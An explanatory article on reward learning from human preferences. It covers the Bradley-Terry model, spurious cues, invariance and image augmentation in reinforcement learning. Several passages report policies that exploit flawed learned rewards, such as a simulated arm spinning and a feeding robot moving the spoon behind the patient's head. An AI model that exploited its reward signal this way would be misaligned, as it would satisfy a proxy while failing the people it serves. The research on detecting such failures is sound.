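# Teaching reward-relevant invariances through similarity judgments and counterfactual examples

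## What a reward learner has to work out

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers from human feedback what people want it to do. In an example that recurs throughout its literature, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop. One person may want the cup kept low so that a favorite mug survives a slip. Another may want it high because steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's perception and a wide clearance prevents collisions. The cup should usually stay away from the laptop too, though a single espresso might pass close by to leave the rest of the table free. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) uses cases like these to separate what changes between people from what stays the same. The wishes conflict, but they all concern the cup's height above the table or its distance from the laptop. A robot that tracks those two quantities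 can serve all of these people, provided it finds out what each one wants.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, or of states and actions, that records one stretch of behavior, such as the positions of the arm and the cup at each moment of one trip. A *feature* is a property of a situation that the reward may depend on, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. A *reward function* gives each state or trajectory a number for how good it is. Researchers assume that the person has a reward function in mind and that the robot cannot access it directly. The robot learns an approximation of it, called a *reward model*, and plans the movements that score highest under that model.

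The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, w for the list of weights and ξ for a trajectory:

$$R_w(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} w^\top \phi(s)$$

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates the coffee task with four features that matter: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to a nearby person, and how upright the cup stays. The workspace also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, each with a true weight of zero. The person who wants the cup low and the person who wants it high can have reward functions that differ only in the weight on height, which is negative for the first and positive for the second.

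Many systems start without such a list and take raw input, such as joint angles, object positions or pixels. An *encoder*, also written φ, is a function that turns this input into a vector of numbers, called its *representation*, before the system computes any reward. A programmer can write the encoder by hand as a list of features, or a neural network can learn it from data. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 100 robotics papers and repeatedly found that representations with more structure better match what people care about but take people more effort to provide.

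### From choices to rewards

A *preference query* asks a person which of two trajectories or answers they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on the answers to such queries. Their contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, took three to five seconds on an average pair, and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment.

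To learn from a choice, a system needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and most work on preferences uses the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. It has since served to rank tennis players as well as language models. For two trajectories A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that the person prefers A is

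$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose that trip A carries the cup 10 cm above the table and passes the laptop at 30 cm, while trip B runs 30 cm above the table and passes the laptop at 20 cm. In units of 10 cm, the features (height, laptop distance) are (1, 3) for A and (3, 2) for B. For simplicity, score each trip once and skip the sum over its states. A person who likes the cup low might have weights of −0.5 on height and +1 on laptop distance. Trip A then earns −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 and trip B earns −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, so

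$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{12.18}{12.18 + 1.65} \approx 0.88$$

For a person who likes the cup high, with weights of +1 and +1, the trips have rewards of 4 and 5, and the probability of choosing A falls to about 0.27.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both doesn't change any probability, so preferences can't determine the zero point of a reward. To handle this, Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to have an average of zero.

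Training searches for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For each query, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. If the first person above picks trip A, the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If that person picks B, the loss is about 2.13, and the training algorithm shifts the model's parameters to make such an answer more probable.

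The formula idealizes the rater. The predicted chance of a mistake shrinks toward zero as the gap between two rewards grows, but real raters keep making mistakes at some constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. The formula also can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of rewards can reproduce them. Fang and colleagues illustrate this limit with rock-paper-scissors. People also overlook features, which Merker and colleagues model by multiplying each feature's contribution by an attention coefficient. When that coefficient is zero, the answer carries no information about the feature's weight.

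### Finding features and weighing them

A learner that starts from raw input has to find features that capture what people care about, then work out how much each one counts for this person and this task. In the simulated tabletop of the *SIRL* paper, a trajectory has 21 states with 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers in all, while the simulated person cares about four features. If the learner is given those features and combines them in a weighted sum, it only has to estimate four weights. Without them, it has to choose among all the functions of 2,037 numbers that its network can express.

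Even when the features are known, working out their weights is not trivial. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who demonstrates the coffee task with care for the cup's angle but passes the laptop at widely varying distances. Perhaps the laptop does not matter to this person, or perhaps keeping track of everything at once was too hard. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where θᵢ is the weight on feature i and βᵢ is the attention it received. Because the two are multiplied, a weight near zero and attention near zero have the same effect on the demonstrations. The robot therefore says that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and the person demonstrates again with that in mind. In later work on preference queries, the same researchers used a related diagnosis of neglected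 features to improve on the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% in simulation when questions were few.

That remedy only works for a feature that the robot already has and can put into words. Mistakes in finding features are harder to fix. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that the choice of features limits which rewards a system can learn, however powerful the function that combines them. If the representation leaves out laptop distance, no weighting can restore it. If the representation includes too much, the weighting stage may put weight on something irrelevant, such as the position of the apple.

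The 2024 review turns both faults into one score. Let φ_H be the person's representation and φ_R the robot's:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum \lVert F^\top \phi_R - \phi_H \rVert_2^2 \; - \; \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over sequences of states, and F is the linear map that best rebuilds the person's representation from the robot's. Missing features raise the error in the first term. The second term is a penalty of λ for every dimension that the robot's representation uses, which discourages unnecessary dimensions. Outside simulation, nobody can observe φ_H directly, so the score is more useful as a statement of the goal than as something to compute.

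### Why a good fit can hide bad features

A network can predict people's choices well without having found the right features. Suppose that in every query the lower trip also runs along the window side of the table, and that both features differ between the two trips by the same amount Δ each time. Under the weighted sum, the reward difference is (w_height + w_side)Δ, so the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the sum of the two weights. The loss is the same whether all the weight is on height or all of it is on the window side, and more queries of the same kind would not separate the two. The window side is here a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with high reward in the training data but does not cause it.

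A network that reads raw states or pixels can build its features from anything in the input. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a comparison conveys at most one bit. In their example, an annotator wants a robot to pick up a large box, but only ever sees a large red box beside a small blue one. A reward model can reach zero training error using color alone, and then favor a small red box over a large blue one.

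Testing the model on fresh comparisons may not expose the error, because those comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the reward network ordered 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on the learned reward succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. The signed difference between spoon and mouth therefore matched the preferences about as well as the distance did, and the network learned the signed difference. That quantity keeps improving after the spoon passes the mouth,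 so the learned reward was higher for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

Other kinds of feedback have the same weakness. Bobu and colleagues observe that a robot shown one demonstration of a cup kept away from a laptop might equally conclude that the person likes upright cups or curved paths. When a person physically corrects a robot by dragging its arm away from a laptop, they also move the arm away from the table edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, treat each of these changes as a possible explanation that a learner could adopt by mistake.

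### Teaching what matters without a list

A direct solution is to ask people which features they care about. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for driving styles. After each comparison, they asked which of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the center of the lane, was most responsible for the choice. The extra question made learning faster in simulation and led to rewards that real users preferred. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences (2024)* also treats what people choose to mention as evidence of what matters to them. Hwang and colleagues accept reasons in free text instead of from a fixed list, such as a remark that one trajectory picks up the large box. They turn the remark into a vector and train the reward model to explain the choice by the part of the trajectory's representation that points in the same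 direction.

All of this requires that the person can say what the relevant features are, and the menu version also requires a programmer to have thought of them beforehand. Bobu, Liu and colleagues doubt that people can always break down what they attend to into separate, teachable concepts. For example, a passenger may know that two rides feel alike but be unable to say why.

Four other sources of information require less from people. Designers can build an *invariance* into training, meaning that the output stays the same under a given change to the input. For example, a designer who is sure that a mug's color is irrelevant can train on copies of each scene with the mug in many colors. People can make similarity judgments, for instance by picking the two most alike of three trajectories, and the learner then adjusts its encoder to place those two close together. They can also review counterfactual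 examples, which are copies of a scene or text that differ from the original in one respect, and mark whether the difference should matter. Finally, designers can use edge-case environments, in which optimizing the reward as currently written produces unwanted behavior. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot searches for such environments so that the designer can revise the reward before deployment.

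In each case, a person responds to a concrete change, scene or behavior instead of listing everything that might matter. This differs from naming features only in degree. Built-in invariances still need a designer who knows what is irrelevant, and Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* that designers often cannot know this. A robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs might reasonably treat a glass one the same way, but some users consider the glass one a cup and want the robot to fetch something else. Peng and colleagues' counterfactual method leaves that decision to the user, but it can vary only visual concepts, such as color or shape, that the system already knows how to edit. In He and Dragan's method, the designer still writes a reward, which in their driving experiments is a weighted sum of six features. Similarity judgments come closest to doing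 without a list of features, but each one provides little information. A choice among three possible pairs conveys at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits and does not reveal which feature made two trajectories look alike.

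## Invariance, relevance and what preference data leaves open

All four of those sources of information serve to teach a learner that certain changes should leave the reward alone. To put this precisely, let g be a change to a trajectory, such as painting the mug blue, and let g(ξ) be the trajectory after the change. A reward function R is *invariant* under g if

$$R(g(\xi)) = R(\xi) \quad \text{for every trajectory } \xi$$

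The equation describes what the person cares about when it concerns the reward they have in mind, and a change that satisfies it is *reward-irrelevant*. For the learned reward model, the equation is a training goal, which the model can miss in two ways. Its reward may change when the person's does not, because of a spurious cue, or stay the same when the person's changes, because the representation lacks a feature. For models that score written answers, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise requires that the score not depend on attributes such as length or style, which have no effect on the true reward.

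### What has to stay the same

A change can leave the reward the same, but it can also leave other things the same, such as the camera image, and these are easy to mix up. Painting the mug changes every camera image of it but not the reward. When the coffee goes cold, the image stays the same but the person values the delivery less. A reward model that receives only the image has to give the hot cup and the cold cup the same reward, however much training it gets.

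The best action can change even when the reward does not. A robot needs a firmer grip to carry a heavier mug, but the person is just as pleased with the delivery. The best action can also stay the same while the rewards differ. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, studied this with a simulated taxi that fetches a passenger from one of four landmarks and drives to another. The destination doesn't affect where the taxi should drive until the passenger is on board. They call a variable *policy irrelevant* in a state if some action is best there whatever value the variable takes.

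Their smallest example shows why a learner can't simply delete a policy-irrelevant variable. The learner first chooses between a step that earns 1 and leads to a state worth 1 more, and a step that earns nothing and leads to a state worth 3. The two later states differ in only one variable, which is policy irrelevant because the same action is best in both. A learner that merges these states will conclude that both first steps lead to the same place, so it will take the step that earns 1 immediately and end up with 2 instead of 3.

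*Equivariance* means that the output changes along with the input in a matching way. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define it by the equation

$$K_g[f(x)] = f(L_g[x])$$

where L_g changes the input and K_g makes the corresponding change to the output. If K_g does nothing, the equation reduces to invariance. Their example is a cart that has to balance a pole. When the pole falls to the left instead of the right, the cart should make the mirror-image move, so the policy is equivariant under mirroring. The reward is invariant, provided that the mirroring applies to the state and the action together. A designer who made the policy invariant as well would get a cart that moves the same way whichever side the pole falls to.

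### Irrelevant for which task, and to whom

The position of the apple is irrelevant to the coffee task, but it becomes essential if the person next asks for the apple. A feature can therefore be irrelevant to one task without being irrelevant to every task a person may set. Irrelevance to every task is a much harder condition to meet, because the equation R(g(ξ)) = R(ξ) has to hold for every reward function in the set.

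The distinction determines what an encoder may discard. If φ(g(ξ)) = φ(ξ), then every reward computed from φ is invariant under g, even if a later task depends on the difference between ξ and g(ξ). A weight of zero on the apple's position, by contrast, is easy to change later. This suggests keeping features in a shared representation that other tasks may need and putting the invariances of a single task into that task's weights, although each task then requires more feedback.

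Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, proposed a cautious rule of this kind. Their algorithm solves a number of source tasks, finds the variables that matter in each, and keeps a variable for new tasks if any source task needed it. Which variables matter depends on what the compressed state must preserve. In their grid-world example, the state consists of two coordinates, a color and a counter. Preserving the value of every action under the best policy requires both coordinates and the color, while preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone, but planning in the compressed version of a new task can then produce a policy worse than the best one. Their guarantees also assume many source tasks. With few source tasks, or with an unusual new task, the rule may drop a variable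 the new task requires.

Some features matter only in certain contexts. The robot's distance from a stove, for example, matters only when the stove is hot. The definition above still counts the distance as relevant, because the equation has to hold for every trajectory and it fails when the stove is hot. But in a dataset where the stove is almost always off, the answers look almost the same as they would if the distance never mattered.

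Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, deal with this by separating what a person prefers from how much a feature counts in the current context. They start from given features and train a small network for each one, φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s), that takes the feature's value and the full state and returns an adjusted value. For example, when the stove is off, the adjusted distance to it should be the same wherever the robot is. To train each network, the robot shows the user two states and asks in which one it better respects that feature. The user can answer "equally", as with two positions near a cold stove. This answer works like a *tie label*, which marks two items as deserving equal reward, but it applies to one feature at a time. With simulated users, the method reached the same accuracy as its baselines with a tenth of the preference queries. Part of that gain comes from assuming,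 in the experiments where context affects one feature, that the user can identify that feature.

Testing changes one at a time can miss features that interact. Suppose the reward for carrying a cup is −(fullness × tilt), with both quantities between 0 and 1. An empty, upright cup has a reward of 0. Filling it or tilting it alone leaves the reward at 0, but doing both gives −1. Separate tests from that starting point would wrongly suggest that fullness and tilt are both irrelevant. If a reward really is invariant under two changes, then it is invariant under their combination, as van der Pol and colleagues note. The cup doesn't contradict this, because invariance must hold on every trajectory and filling a tilted cup changes its reward. In practice, nobody can test every trajectory.

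The definition doesn't settle disagreements between people either. Swapping a ceramic mug for a glass one changes the reward for the user who would call the glass one a cup, but not for other users. Both reward functions are valid, but they have different invariances. A robot that serves both kinds of user has to represent the vessel's material and learn from each person how much it affects the reward. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found similar variation when they asked 12 people in person how context should change a robot's behavior.

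### A calculation with size and color

Whether preference queries can teach an invariance depends on what the queries contain. In the example of the toy box from Hwang and colleagues, the person always sees a large red box beside a small blue one and always prefers the large one. Give each box a size feature (1 if large, 0 if small) and a color feature (1 if red, 0 if blue), and let the reward be

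$$R = w_{\text{size}} \cdot \text{size} + w_{\text{red}} \cdot \text{red}$$

The large red box has reward w_size + w_red and the small blue one has reward 0. The probability of the observed choice is therefore 1/(1 + e^−(w_size + w_red)), which depends only on the sum of the weights, as it did for height and the window side. The training data never compared a large blue box with a small red one, for which the difference in reward is w_size − w_red.

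| Weights (size, red) | Probability of choosing large red over small blue | Probability of choosing large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three fit the training data equally well. On the new query, the weights (0, 1) wrongly give the small box the higher reward, and the weights (0.5, 0.5) give both boxes the same reward. Other weights also fit, including (2, −1), which penalizes red.

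Something other than the data has to determine which of them the model learns. Training often uses weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are (0.5 + d, 0.5 − d), their squares add up to 0.5 + 2d², which is smallest at d = 0, so in this simple model weight decay favors the equal weights that give a coin toss. A network that reads pixels may well do worse, because color is easier to extract from an image than size.

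Hwang and colleagues ran almost exactly this test in simulation. Each scene had two cubes of different sizes, and the robot had to pick, push, place or pull the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing. They trained a standard preference model for each task on 1,000 comparisons, giving it a list of each cube's color, size and position. With the original colors, the models' accuracy on new comparisons was between 98% and 100%. With the colors swapped, it was 54% for picking, 83% for placing, 87% for pulling and 99% for pushing. Guessing would score 50%, so the picking model had learned almost nothing about size.

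With camera images as input and 500 comparisons per task, the damage was greater. Accuracy on pulling fell from 100% to 5%, far worse than guessing, so the model was following color almost perfectly. Accuracy on picking fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Those two figures add up to 100%, as they would for a model that used only color. In another simulator, with background color as the cue, the standard model scored 23% and 11% on two tasks after the backgrounds were swapped. Adding the stated reason for each choice, the paper's proposed remedy, raised those scores to 79% and 90%.

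### When a policy optimizes the learned reward

The researchers swapped the colors deliberately as a test, but a policy trained to maximize a learned reward can produce a similar shift without any change to the environment, because training pushes it toward whatever states score highest. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that predicts preferences well on new comparisons but leads to poor behavior when a policy optimizes it. One of their examples is the feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head.

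They used the same procedure for each task. They trained an expert policy on the true reward and mixed in random actions at six rates, from none to all, to obtain trajectories of varying quality. They then labeled every pair of trajectories according to the true reward, trained a network on these labels, and used the network's output as the reward for a million steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Besides feeding, the tasks included Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each entry below gives the network's accuracy on unseen comparisons, then the resulting policy's success rate.

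| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 4.0% | 96.2%, 5.3% | 96.6%, 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 5.7% | 96.0%, 43.7% | 97.6%, 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 86.9%, 0.0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failure came from the learned reward, not from the reinforcement learning. With the largest dataset, the failing Reacher policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful policy scored 3.4, so the optimizer had found a policy with a high learned reward. Under the true reward, the same two policies scored −42.7 and −5.6.

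The failing Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, and the network learned a small positive dependence on speed. This does little harm within the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of speed adds 0.1 to the predicted reward and that speeds in the data stay below 5. Speed then never contributes more than 0.5 in the data, but a policy that spins at 200 gains 20, which outweighs everything the network learned about the target. This also explains how the network could rank folded arms below successful reaches in training and still give its top score to a folded arm that spins very fast.

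Tien and colleagues call rotation speed a *distractor*, an input with no effect on the true reward. Reacher has several, including the joint angles and the target's coordinates. Removing them improved performance drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because there the network misused a relevant input, the signed distance between spoon and mouth.

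The researchers then made the labels noisy by simulating raters who choose at random in proportion to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, raters who discount early parts of a trajectory, raters who skip pairs in which both trajectories are poor, and raters who give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high while the policies got much worse. This happened even with the Bradley-Terry rater, which mislabeled under 3% of the pairs. In one comparison, a model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behavior than a model with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

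Hiding a relevant input hurt performance most. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed the food's location from the inputs. The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time with all the relevant inputs, but only 4% without the food's location, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth and spilled what was on it. A policy with the same restricted inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. So the robot could feed the patient without that input, but the input was needed to infer what the person wanted.

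In the itch-scratching task, the tool has to touch the right spot, move far enough from its last point of contact, and stay below a maximum force. As in the cup example, the reward depends on how several quantities interact, but here there are more of them. The network had all of these quantities as inputs but could not combine them into a reward for scratching, even with more data and perfect labels. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

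Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the training data from the states and actions that the final policy visited, and used its output to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For the feeding robot it was 4.7 with the food visible and 45.7 without. They also compared reward functions directly using EPIC, a distance that depends on the states chosen for the comparison. A reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels on the training states (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the states that the policies went on to visit (0.164 against 0.130). A larger network was likewise closer than a smaller one on the training states and farther on the visited states. In both cases, choosing a model by its distance on the training distribution alone would have led to the wrong choice.

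Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse. The penalty was the estimated divergence, subtracted from the reward, and the policy found ways to exploit it as well.

### Confusion in a fixed dataset

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the *offline* setting, where the learner has a fixed set of trajectories and can't gather more. They built six small grid-world tasks with planted cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success in the data, even though an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal's position or the key's color follows a pattern in about 90% of the training scenes and varies freely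 in testing. They limited low-reward trajectories to at most a tenth of the data, reasoning that real datasets contain few failures when failing is expensive.

Standard preference learning was erratic on a task in which the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap. Its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned to rely on the planted cue and failed outright. The researchers' method sorts trajectories into one ranked list and queries the trajectory whose rank would give the most information about the network's weights. A ranked list also yields many comparisons without extra queries, since A over B and B over C imply A over C. This method raised the average on the lava task to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. In a separate set of 25 runs per method, the standard approach failed six times and the ranking method twice,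 a difference that is suggestive at best (p = 0.08). Every method did badly on the task of walking to a particular door.

### Would more preference data be enough?

Another thousand choices between large red and small blue boxes would leave the three rows of the first table tied. Tien and colleagues' datasets are limited in a similar but milder way. The largest has 52,326 comparisons, which are all the possible pairs among just 324 trajectories. It has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest dataset but only about 8 times as many trajectories, so the additional labels mostly described behavior the network had already seen.

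How well the data separates the possible weights depends on how often it breaks the pattern. Suppose the person answers one query with a large blue box and a small red one, and picks the large box. The loss on that query is 0.31 for the weights (1, 0), 0.69 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1.31 for (0, 1), so this one answer distinguishes weights that a thousand answers that fit the pattern could not. Chen and colleagues' position and color tasks contain such exceptions in about a tenth of their scenes, and the networks still went wrong, so a few exceptions may not be enough when a neural network learns from a few hundred comparisons. With 900 comparisons, some runs of the standard method still failed. With 1,500, its results became as consistent as those of Chen and colleagues' own method, which had used 300 answers.

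Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task while keeping color and size perfectly paired within each task. A standard preference model, which did not receive the stated reasons, learned two tasks together, picking with the large cube red and placing with the large cube blue. Its accuracy on picking with swapped colors was 57%, 63%, 60% and 69% at 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons. On placing, it rose from 67% to 82% and then fell to 77%. With three runs per setting, these small changes could easily be noise. The researchers' own model, which did receive the reasons, gained more from the extra data, rising from 73% to 91% on picking. Training on more varied tasks helped the standard model more than adding comparisons did. When the image-based model learned all four tasks together, with the large cube red in two and blue in the other two, accuracy with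 swapped colors went from 5% to 59% on pulling and from 17% to 53% on picking.

More data can do harm when the labels contain errors. With the Bradley-Terry rater, Tien and colleagues got worse policies from the larger dataset than from the smaller one, although the share of wrong labels was nearly the same in both. More comparisons also can't make up for an input the model doesn't have, like the missing food.

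In some cases, more data is enough. When Tien and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the learned reward was badly wrong with 780 comparisons and roughly right with 7,140. They attribute this to the true reward depending essentially on forward speed alone, which the network received directly as an input.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what several kinds of feedback would leave undecided about the reward function even with unlimited data. It groups together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, which no learner can tell apart. Here "invariance" means that the data stays the same when the reward function changes, the reverse of the sense used above. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same decision.

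Comparisons of complete trajectories from a starting state, with Bradley-Terry noise, leave the reward undetermined in two ways. The first is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. Along a trajectory these additions cancel except for −Φ at the start, so if all starting states have the same Φ, the comparisons don't change. The best policies don't change either, so this ambiguity is harmless. The second is that any step that can't occur in the training environment can have any reward, such as reaching for a large blue box if training never includes one. This makes no difference while the robot stays in that environment, but those steps may matter in a new one.

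Demonstrations leave more open because, roughly speaking, they reveal an action's average reward over its possible outcomes and not the reward of each outcome. Suppose a fast turn spills the coffee half the time. Three reward functions give no spill and a spill +2 and −2, 0 and 0, or −2 and +2, respectively, and under all three the turn's average reward is 0. In a kitchen with a slippery floor, where the fast turn always spills, the same functions give −2, 0 and +2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the two environments behave differently, the learned reward can take any value. They suggest using feedback from several environments to narrow the possibilities, which fits the gain that Hwang and colleagues saw when color and size were paired differently across tasks.

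All of this assumes that people choose according to the model. Preference data leaves another gap when episodes can end early. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no preference between clips of equal length. But a robot whose episode ends when it reaches the counter should hurry there if each step gives a reward of −1, and delay if each step gives +1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that preferences can't separate such rewards under the usual model, even though the best policies differ.

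Choosing queries more cleverly or collecting them in rounds has had limited success. Two established ways of picking informative comparisons did no better than random choice in most of Chen and colleagues' tasks. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving reported a similar result for reward models of text in 2022, when picking examples by the disagreement within a group of models did no better than random sampling. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of taking ten trajectories from the latest policy, labeling them against each other and against the old ones, and continuing training. The new labels therefore covered the policy's current behavior. Accuracy on comparisons remained high, but the policies still performed poorly.

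Disagreement between models at least shows that the data has left something open. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes 25 reward models for language tasks that were almost equally accurate on data like their training data but disagreed on data from other sources. Models from differently initialized pretraining runs agreed least. Combining several models into one score reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not end it, because all the models shared some errors. For example, if every model has learned that red boxes are better, comparing their scores will not reveal the mistake.

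## Invariances the designer builds in

A designer who already knows that color is irrelevant can decide between a reward for red boxes and a reward for large boxes without asking the person anything more. The designer repaints both boxes in each recorded comparison at random in red or blue and keeps the person's answer. This is *data augmentation*, adding altered copies of training inputs while keeping their labels or actions. Afterward, a quarter of the comparisons show a large red box beside a small blue one, a quarter show a large blue box beside a small red one, and in the remaining half the colors match. The three sets of weights that tied on the original data now have average losses of 0.31 for (1, 0), 0.49 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.75 for (0, 1). Whatever the weight on size, the loss is now lowest when the weight on red is zero.

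The person supplied no new information here. The invariance came entirely from the designer's belief about color, so a mistaken belief would hurt as much as a correct one helps. Researchers developed most of these techniques for policies that learn from camera images and receive the true reward. The same mathematics applies to reward models, but the gains reported below are mostly in control.

### Shifting and recoloring the picture

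A reinforcement learning agent stores its experience as steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Many algorithms learn a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action and γ discounts later rewards.

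When the states are images, the network can memorize them. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, trained Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, with image encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. The larger encoders performed worse, a clear sign of overfitting. The researchers then shifted each 84 × 84 image by up to 4 pixels in each direction, by adding a 4-pixel border of repeated edge pixels and cutting out an 84 × 84 window at a random position. The algorithm drew a new shift every time it took an image from memory, while the agent still acted on unaltered images. With the shifts, encoders of all sizes performed about equally well.

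Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, tested ten alterations in a method called RAD, which trains directly on the altered copies and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Some alterations move or hide parts of the image. Others, such as *color jitter* and *random convolution*, change its colors. Color jitter adds noise to hue, saturation and brightness, while random convolution passes the image through a network layer with random weights. The agent receives several consecutive frames at once so it can judge speed, and RAD alters all of them in the same way to preserve the motion.

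In 2020, RAD raised Soft Actor-Critic's score on a simulated walking task from 42 to 918, with both learning from images for 500,000 steps. An agent that received exact joint positions instead of images scored 948. Laskin and colleagues then tested two effects of cropping separately: hiding the border and moving the picture. Moving the picture brought the benefit, and hiding the border had little effect. According to *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), augmentation had become an essential part of several image-based algorithms within about a year.

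### Averaging over altered copies

Kostrikov and colleagues also stated what a designer assumes when altering an image. Let f be the alteration and ν its random setting, such as "3 pixels left and 1 up". The alteration is harmless if

$$Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, \nu), a) \quad \text{for every } s, a \text{ and } \nu$$

If this holds, two shifted copies of one image give two estimates of the same number, and their average is less noisy than either. The researchers' method, DrQ, uses this twice. It computes the target for step i from K altered copies of the next state:

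$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s'_i, \nu'_{i,k}),\, a'_{i,k}\big)$$

Then it trains the Q-function to match that one target on M altered copies of the current state, across a batch of N steps:

$$L = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(Q(f(s_i, \nu_{i,m}),\, a_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the two copies of the next state have Q-values of 8 and 10. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If the network gives 9.5 and 8.5 for the two copies of the current state, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, and the loss is their average, 0.26. With K = M = 1, the method reduces to RAD, apart from the choice of alteration.

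After 500,000 steps, DrQ with K = M = 2 had the highest average score on each of the six control tasks among the image-based methods Kostrikov and colleagues compared, though some margins were smaller than the spread between runs. They used only shifts because flips and rotations, which are harmless in image classification, often change the reward in a control task.

### Penalizing disagreement

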